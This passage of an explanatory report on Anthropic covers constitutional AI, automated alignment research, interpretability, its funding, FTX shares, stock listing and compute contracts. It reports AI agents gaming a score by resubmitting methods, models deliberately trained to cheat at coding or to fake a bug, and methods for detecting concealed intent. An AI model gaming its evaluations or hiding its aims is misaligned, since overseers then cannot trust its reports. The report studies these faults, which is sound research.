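3. The new model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices trained a scoring system, and reinforcement learning then pushed the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

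In Techyes' *Ai startup anthropic constitutional ai safety*, Jared Kaplan sums up the idea as asking a model, instead of a person, which response is "more in accord with a given principle". People still supplied the judgments about helpfulness. Testers found the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels, and less evasive. (Who should write the principles is a separate question. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft an alternative list.)

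The largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters, under a third as many as GPT-3. Bigger models were better at judging answers, but in 2024 researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made a version of the method work with a model of 7 billion parameters. Outsiders could have done this research with any reasonably good model they were free to retrain. There were few of those in 2022, so Anthropic's own model probably gave it a head start of about a year.

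By 2026 Claude could do some of the research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The agents had up to 48 hours per fault. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. For each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

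$\text{closed} = \dfrac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by improving one and neglecting the rest. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

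The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven faults the researchers tackled, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The researchers got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy results. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

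Outsiders could have done almost all of this. The models being repaired were open and had 2 to 7 billion parameters, the code is public, and an agent costs about $4 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 per fault, plus chip rental. The work requires a frontier model, but researchers can pay to use one that someone else has built.

One experiment did need Anthropic's help, because outsiders could not otherwise have obtained the model it used, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining this model with about 2,400 examples, which raised its score on a simulated audit to 65 per cent. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the score doesn't measure alignment in general.

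Research that no benchmark can score is a harder problem. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents catch, even if the AI doing it has no wish to deceive. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that can't be scored by a benchmark.

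### Looking inside Claude

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied a way round this to Claude 3 Sonnet. They took $x$, the list of numbers in which the model holds its state halfway through its layers, and trained a second network to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions:

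$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction (a "feature"), and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalised activity, so only a few features could be active at once, which pushed each one towards a single meaning.

The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at a time on average. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. They also found features for flattery, deception and bugs in code. The dictionary was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

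Sonnet was the middle-sized model of its family. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, had already used the same approach on small open models in 2023. Anthropic added evidence that it works on a large commercial model. OpenAI published a 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 a few weeks later. Each company could do this because it had its model's weights (parameters), and an outsider with the weights and enough chips could have done it too.

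Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a cheaper method. They asked which words the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if someone nudged its internal state at a middle layer. They averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

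where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $t'$ is that position or any later one. Multiplying a state by $J_\ell$ and decoding the result as though it came from the final layer gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, whether or not it ever says them.

To test this, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, Claude answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of a concept into a sayable part and everything else. The sayable part held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at equal strength. The paper compares the sayable part to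 the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious thought in people, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

The method could help safety researchers find what a model doesn't disclose. In a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat at coding, it detected words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's reply to an ordinary request. The researchers also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a set of transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug. Suppressing the ethics-related directions raised the score to 0.22, which suggests that those directions caused most of the improvement.

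Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes his results. He reproduced the core claims with only 25 prompts, though some effects were weaker. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model. His team also got reasonable results from a much larger open model in about an hour on eight chips. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a smaller example.

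An outsider with open weights could therefore have made the main discovery. The failed experiments don't rule out the second premise, because the richer effects may appear only in stronger models. But Anthropic did most of the work on Sonnet 4.5, which was ten months old and no longer its best model. None of the four studies needed a model ahead of everyone else's, and only parts of the two from 2026 clearly needed Anthropic's unreleased models or training data.

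Matuschak had questioned Anthropic's influence on other laboratories, but the evidence for it is better here. Nanda writes that he wants to use the new method to audit Gemini, Google's model. He expects it to be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting explanations that other methods would have to confirm.

### What Anthropic publishes and what it withholds

Anthropic publishes most of its safety methods, sometimes with code or data. It generally withholds research that would make models more capable, and it doesn't disclose Claude's parameter count or full training recipe. Even Gurnee and colleagues give layer positions as percentages of the model's depth.

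The line between safety and capability research is not always clear. Constitutional AI made Claude both safer and a better product. The automated researchers could presumably work on capability benchmarks just as well as safety ones. Chen and colleagues made their code public, though they worry that alignment will progress more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

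Anthropic has also drawn criticism for publishing much of its work on its own website without peer review. Some of its papers are peer reviewed, such as a study of flattery in chatbots that appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2024. But most of its interpretability papers appear on Transformer Circuits Thread, which the company runs. Anthropic then writes and publishes the research and owns the model being studied, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself.

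Anthropic can also oversell its results. In its plain-language summary of the workspace paper, it wrote that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" when researchers blocked the part it can put into words. In the paper itself, Gurnee and colleagues wrote only that the model "struggles to perform more complex forms of internal reasoning".

The invited commentaries partly served as peer review. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned the researchers over several weeks before publication. They pointed out that nobody had shown whether ideas enter the model's workspace all at once, as the two neuroscientists believe happens in the brain, and the researchers added new analyses on that point. Nanda called the reflection training "very cool" but weak evidence for the main claims. But Anthropic chose these reviewers, and none of them could have stopped publication.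 A journal's reviewers could have, but they probably wouldn't have had access to Claude's weights, so Nanda's attempt to repeat the work on an open model was in some ways a tougher check than they could have made.

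## Investors from the first rounds to the stock market

Most of Anthropic's first investors shared its founders' worries about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent heavily on reducing the risk from AI, led the $124 million round of May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a funder close to effective altruism, also invested. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested too, though he has no particular tie to the movement. Tallinn said in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that it was also proliferation.

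In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. About $500 million of it came from the crypto exchange FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was then one of the best-known donors in effective altruism. His companies had by then supplied about 71 per cent of all the money Anthropic had raised.

### The FTX shares

Bankman-Fried's investment gave him no say in the company. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he was optimistic about AI and cared about safety. But Amodei said he had also seen enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him shares without votes. CNBC had reported in 2024 that the shares carried no votes, but the account of the warning signs relies on Amodei's memory, which Bankman-Fried's later fraud conviction may have influenced. If Amodei did see them at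 the time, he still let Bankman-Fried provide most of the company's funding.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Anthropic had already received FTX's money and risked having to return some of it. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that the bankrupt firm paid out in its last two years, if the firm was trying to cheat its creditors or got too little in return. A recipient who gave fair value in good faith can generally keep the money. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received gifts from FTX, agreed to return about $27 million. Anthropic had sold FTX shares that were soon worth more than FTX had paid, so the estate was better off keeping them than suing.

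FTX's stake passed to the liquidators, who could sell it to buyers Anthropic hadn't chosen. The shares carried no votes, so those buyers wouldn't get any. By 2024 the stake had shrunk from 13.56 per cent of the company to about 7.8 per cent because Anthropic had issued new shares to other investors, according to the Ukrainian financial site Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026).

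The FTX estate sold about 29.5 million shares for $884 million in the spring of 2024, and the remaining 15 million or so for $452 million by June. The total was about $1.336 billion, or roughly $30 a share, according to iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas*. News stories often give the proceeds of the first part, $884 million, as the total. One of the buyers was Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried began his career. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, describes the prices as "firesale".

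The liquidators seem to have got a fair price. They sold 7.84 per cent for $1.336 billion, which values the whole company at about $17 billion. Press reports put Anthropic's valuation at about $18 billion when Menlo Ventures invested early that year, so the estate got close to the going rate even though its shares carried no votes.

The sale also provided only 8 or 9 per cent of the money for FTX's creditors, since the plan that a court approved in October 2024 set aside between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion for them. Most customers were due at least 118 per cent of their claims, but the plan valued those claims at the low crypto prices of November 2022, so customers who had kept bitcoin at FTX got back far less than their coins were worth when they were repaid.

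### From believers to ordinary investors

The table lists Anthropic's main funding rounds. The valuations are "post-money", which means they include the money raised in that round. The April 2022 valuation is an estimate based on the price and size of FTX's stake, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from press reports.

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Not disclosed | Jaan Tallinn |
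| April 2022 | $580 million | About $3.7 billion | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 | $450 million | About $4 billion | Spark Capital |
| Early 2024 | $750 million | About $18 billion | Menlo Ventures |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, with Fidelity and Lightspeed |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue, with D.E. Shaw, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, Iconiq and MGX |
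| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |

The list of February 2026 investors comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). The May list comes from an unofficial tracker, anthropic-stock.pages.dev's *Anthropic closes record $65B Series H at a $965B valuation* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* notes that the May total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised.

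After FTX, every lead investor was a venture capital firm, an asset manager or a state fund. Some may well care about AI safety, but they manage other people's money and have to earn a return on it. The fifth premise of the founding argument is that the company can stay bound to its purpose while earning enough to pay for frontier AI development. This was easier to do when Tallinn was the main backer.

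On the other hand, the later investors got much less of the company for their money. FTX paid $500 million for more than an eighth of Anthropic. In each of the last three rounds, which raised $108 billion in total, the new investors received only 7 or 8 per cent. Because Anthropic can raise $65 billion by selling a fifteenth of itself, it can turn down an investor who wants too much influence.

The valuations rose quickly, but revenue rose faster. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a year) had passed $5 billion by August 2025, as Anthropic (2025) announced with the $13 billion round. It was $14 billion in February 2026, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and about $47 billion in May. So investors valued the company at up to 37 times its run-rate revenue in September 2025, but only about 21 times in May 2026. They were paying for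 growth that had mostly already happened, and would expect it to continue.

### Money from the Gulf

In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of the FTX shares, citing national security. Anthropic hadn't ruled out the whole region, and the largest buyer in the FTX estate's first sale was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, which paid about $500 million. Anthropic received none of the money because the estate was the seller.

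A little over a year later, in July 2025, WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would itself seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected the decision to enrich "dictators" and wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without money from the Middle East. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, which was more than Anthropic's latest valuation at the time. He also distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of the technology. Anthropic opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf because a government with the chips on its soil could seize them or use them as leverage. Amodei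 wanted purely financial investment, and a shareholder with no votes or board seat would not have that power.

Amodei himself made many of the arguments against taking money from Qatar and the Emirates. An investor who might join the next round has some influence even without votes, because the company will want to keep it happy. He worried that the largest sums might come with requests for something more, so he proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to any, then holding firm. He also expected outsiders to call the company hypocritical, because he had written the previous October that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and both countries are hereditary monarchies.

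Amodei thought the charge of hypocrisy was unfair. In his view, a company can consistently want a rule that nobody takes this money and still take it once everyone else does. His reasoning matches the case in the earlier example of developers A and B where a company that behaves well alone loses ground and changes nothing. It is sound up to a point, but it would excuse almost anything a rival was already doing, so a company that relies on it needs an independent limit. Amodei named one, which was refusing to hand over control of the data centres.

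Anthropic has raised money from Gulf investors. It listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that has also invested in OpenAI, co-led the February 2026 round. Anthropic's announcements did not break down the amounts by investor, so it is impossible to say how much of the money came from the Gulf.

With hindsight, Anthropic probably could have managed without this money. The company held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, which was 80 per cent of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that it has "spent very little money". Unspent cash is still useful, because a company that signs contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of compute has to convince suppliers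 that it can pay. Amodei also couldn't have known in July 2025 that investors would offer $65 billion in a single round ten months later. But he justified the decision by saying that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without this money, and that now looks overstated.

Nobody has published evidence that a Gulf investor got anything except shares. That is mildly reassuring, though outsiders would find it hard to spot the kind of favours Amodei worried about. The public learned his reasons for seeking Gulf investment only through a leak.

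### The listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and on 10 November it proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. According to The Tech Portal, demand was high enough that Anthropic raised the price and increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million. It set the final price at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day.

Reports of how much it raised vary because they count different things:

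| What is counted | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original public offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Extra shares sold to the banks | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Whole public offering | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Everything | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic itself received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and all $26.0 billion from the private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). In one week it raised more than 80% as much as it had in its entire history until then. The private buyers, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid the same price as the public but received non-voting shares.

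The extra shares came from an arrangement called a greenshoe. The banks running an offering sell more shares than the company has issued, in this case 15 per cent more, and have to obtain the difference afterwards. If the price rises, they buy those shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they buy them on the market, which props up the price. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day, and the banks bought all 147 million from the company. On 24 November the shares fell below the offer price of $83. If the banks had waited until then, they could have bought some of the shares more cheaply on the market, and Anthropic would have missed out on part of the $12.2 billion.

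The shares first traded at $111.50, 34 per cent above the offer price. They reached $115.10 that day and closed at $97.17, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026). Anthropic would have raised almost $16 billion more if it had sold the shares at the closing price. Companies usually accept some loss of this kind because they have to set a price before anyone knows what the market will pay.

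The shares sank over the next two weeks, to as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then rose for six sessions in a row to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed that day at $121.04. They slipped to $117.12 in overnight trading after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

On 30 November, in the middle of that rally, Amodei announced the delay in training the next model. Shareholders evidently didn't punish the company much for it, though the delay was short and a rising market could have hidden some disappointment. Investors also may not have expected larger sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks that in the prospectus Anthropic played down the danger from AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

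### Two ways of counting the company

At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion based on its roughly 13 billion existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis. The fully diluted count, about 18 billion, includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those that staff will receive if they stay long enough or if they use their options to buy stock at a fixed price.

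News reports of a company's market value normally use the lower count. It leaves out claims that are almost certain to become shares, because an employee who has the right to buy at $5 is very unlikely to let that right lapse when the shares trade at $97. The fully diluted count is slightly too high, since some staff will leave before their shares are due and others will pay the company for theirs. Anthropic also had convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Mowshowitz argues that these were effectively shares even before the listing, because their holders had so much to gain by converting.

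Private funding rounds generally use the fully diluted count, so the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 compares with $1.5 trillion, a rise of about 55 per cent in six months. New cash made up more than $100 billion of the increase. At the close on 3 December, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, or $2.2 trillion fully diluted.

The distinction matters for anyone who wants to know what FTX's creditors missed. The estate sold 44.54 million shares. In September 2026 Anthropic split each share into ten, so these became 445.4 million. At the offer price they would have been worth

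445.4 million × $83 ≈ $37.0 billion,

which is nearly 28 times what the estate received. At the first day's close the figure is $43.3 billion, and at the close on 3 December it is $53.9 billion.

This calculation assumes that the estate kept every share and bought no more. Later funding rounds would have reduced its percentage of the company, to around 2.5 per cent fully diluted, but not its number of shares. The market price already reflects all the shares Anthropic has issued since, so the $43.3 billion figure needs no adjustment for further dilution, although Minfin cautions that it doesn't include one.

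EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) bases its much larger figure on 7.84 per cent of a $1.5 trillion company, and notes that this is before later dilution. To keep 7.84 per cent, the estate would have had to buy that share of all the new stock, at a cost of about $8.5 billion in the three largest private rounds alone. A bankrupt exchange that owed its customers billions could not have done that.

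The estate would have held more than 0.5 per cent of Anthropic, and holders of that size agreed not to sell some of their shares for up to a year. It therefore could not have turned the full $37 billion into cash on the day of the listing. Its creditors, who had been waiting since 2022, might not have received the last of their money until late 2027, and that last payment would have depended on the share price at the time.

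## Cloud partners, chips and the competition reviews

Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, and as much electricity as a city uses. A start-up can't build all that in time to keep up with its rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own huge data centres, which they rent out over the internet as cloud computing. They also sell to most large businesses, which find it easier to add Claude to an existing cloud account than to sign up with a new supplier.

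Anthropic's main cloud partners are also its investors. Amazon, for example, invests in Anthropic, which spends much of the money on Amazon's computers. Anthropic then sells Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon keeps a cut of the sales. Amazon's stake also gains value as Anthropic grows. According to The Tech Portal, the stake was worth more than $100 billion at the listing's offer price.

A supplier that funds its own customer can make demand for its product look stronger than it is. That was a fair worry in 2023, when Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so almost everything it paid Amazon was investors' money. The concern was weaker by April 2026, when Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Amazon's past and promised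 funding came to at most $33 billion, so customers and other investors will have to supply at least two-thirds of that spending.

### Amazon and Trainium

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Amazon bought notes convertible into non-voting shares. Anthropic made Amazon its primary cloud provider, agreed to train and run models on Amazon's own chips, and promised Amazon's customers access to future versions of Claude. None of this was exclusive. In November 2024 Amazon promised another $4 billion, and Anthropic also named Amazon its primary training partner.

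Most AI developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, which are powerful but expensive. Amazon designed Trainium as a cheaper alternative, but a new chip is of little use without good software. In 2024 Anthropic said its engineers were writing kernels for Trainium, which are small programs that specify exactly how a chip carries out an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A badly written kernel leaves parts of the chip idle until data arrives. Anthropic also contributed to Amazon's general software for Trainium and worked with Amazon's chip designers on later versions of the chip. This gave Amazon a customer that could test its chips on some of the hardest work in the industry.

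By October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, a group of data centres in three states, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. That December Amazon launched a Trainium3 server that it said had more than four times the computing power of its predecessor, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025). The new server holds up to 144 chips, compared with 64 in the old one, so each chip is only about twice as fast.

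The April 2026 deal gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, measured by the power the data centres draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic said it expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. It also admitted that rapid growth had made Claude less reliable at busy times.

Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more, with conditions. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon has an option to invest another $5 billion and has provided a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers compute on schedule. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts Amazon's potential financing at $15 billion, so the facility and the option probably make up the $20 billion.

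### The other suppliers

Google's relationship with Anthropic is older than Amazon's. In October 2022, Google and Anthropic signed a letter setting out Google's rights. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and develops Gemini, which competes directly with Claude. In October 2025, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring more than a gigawatt of computing capacity online by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. Anthropic has since agreed to lease many more TPUs through Broadcom, which helps Google make them.

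In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing, running on Nvidia chips, from Microsoft, OpenAI's best-known backer. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that Nvidia offered to invest up to $10 billion in return and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Together, these investments could have covered half of the initial purchase, a much larger share than in the 2026 Amazon deal.

In May 2026, Anthropic rented capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre built by xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX. The agreements could cost up to $84.5 billion, according to the draft prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, and by October that maximum had grown to $120.5 billion. Over the summer, Anthropic also signed deals with AMD, which is Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and with Nscale, which is developing a data centre in West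 Virginia.

The table lists the largest deals. The terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the updated amount for Google comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
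| Google | TPUs | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver |
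| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Probably over $20 billion | Not stated | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

The SpaceX deal is the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceX, a competitor, can also end it. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for capacity that SpaceX could withdraw in three months.

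### Running one model on several kinds of chip

Each type of chip has its own software and memory layout, and rounds numbers slightly differently. A kernel written for Trainium won't run on a TPU, so engineers have to write and tune the most important parts of the system several times. They also have to check that Claude gives equally good answers on every chip.

In September 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse, Anthropic reported that it had found three overlapping bugs, two of which affected TPUs. One of these sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The other was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and sometimes made the system skip the most likely next words. The bugs affected different machines at different rates, so only some users got bad answers, which made the cause harder to find.

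Anthropic has built software that spreads work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from two makers, so it can move work to whichever chip does it most cheaply. It told investors that this lowers costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. A company that could use only Nvidia's chips would have to accept Nvidia's prices or go without. Anthropic is also unusually valuable to Amazon and Google, because few other developers can use their chips on this scale.

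Anthropic can threaten to take its next order elsewhere, but this bargaining power is limited because it can't withdraw the orders it has already placed and because compute is scarce. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and haven't been willing to supply all the capacity it needs. In response, Anthropic has a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases the chips itself and other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day running of data centres.

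The choice of chip also affects borrowing. Lenders who finance chips want to be able to rent the chips to someone else if Anthropic stops paying, and fewer companies can use TPUs than Nvidia GPUs. In October 2026 several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains that if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference. If Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, noted that such guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial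 system.

### $895.4 billion

In its updated prospectus of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year. A later version of the prospectus put total commitments at $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed amounts.

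Anthropic orders most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much customers will want. It guessed too low for the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. This was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter turned into a loss of $567 million in the third. If it guesses too high, it will owe rent on chips it can't use profitably.

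The payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030:

$\dfrac{447.5 - 69.8}{3.25} \approx 116$

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 57 per cent of revenue. This table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need for the payments to remain at that share. The last column compares that revenue with third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year, about $68 billion.

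| Period | Payments per year | Revenue needed per year | Multiple of third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $123 billion | 1.8 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $205 billion | 3.0 |

This estimate is rough, because payments and accounting costs don't always fall in the same periods, and Anthropic will probably buy more compute than it has committed to. Most companies of this size would struggle to triple their revenue, but Anthropic's grew 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, and at that rate it would triple in less than a year. The danger is that growth stops while most of the payments are still to come.

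### How much freedom to slow down is left

The commitments restrict Anthropic less in a short pause than in a long one. If it stops training a model for six weeks, as it announced on 30 November 2026, it still owes the same rent but can use the chips for something else. In the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. Anthropic says customers want more than it can supply, and it manages its compute as a single pool, so a short break in training could bring in extra revenue.

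If Anthropic paused for a long time and its rivals didn't, customers would gradually leave for better models. They could leave quickly, because about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales with limited long-term commitments, according to International Business Times Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. But Anthropic said in the September draft of its prospectus that it either couldn't cancel about 80 per cent of its planned infrastructure spending or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity.

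With the $117.6 billion it raised in its listing, before fees, Anthropic would have had about $249 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace, it made only the payments it has already promised, and its other expenses continued at about $21 billion a year, that money would last until roughly the end of 2030. If revenue immediately fell by half, the money would last until the summer of 2029. Anthropic could therefore probably afford to pause for a year or two, but its shareholders would lose a great deal of money, and it would still owe almost $450 billion after 2030.

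Anthropic can pay some of the rent it owes Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, normally at 9 per cent interest. If it misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15 per cent discount. Anthropic doesn't have to issue the notes, but it would be most likely to need them when its revenue was falling.

These contracts make it harder to defend the fifth premise of the founding argument, that Anthropic can stay bound to its purpose while earning the money it needs. The six-week delay is little evidence either way, since it may have cost almost nothing. The contracts also give Anthropic a financial reason to prefer a slowdown that applies to every developer, because customers would then have no better model to switch to.

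### Two British decisions

The CMA looked at whether Amazon and Google had gained enough influence over Anthropic to count as a merger. Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, it could investigate further only if two conditions were met, along with a time limit:

1. The companies had "ceased to be distinct". Full ownership isn't necessary. "Material influence" over the smaller company's commercial policy is enough.
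2. The smaller company had UK turnover above £70 million, or the two together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK.

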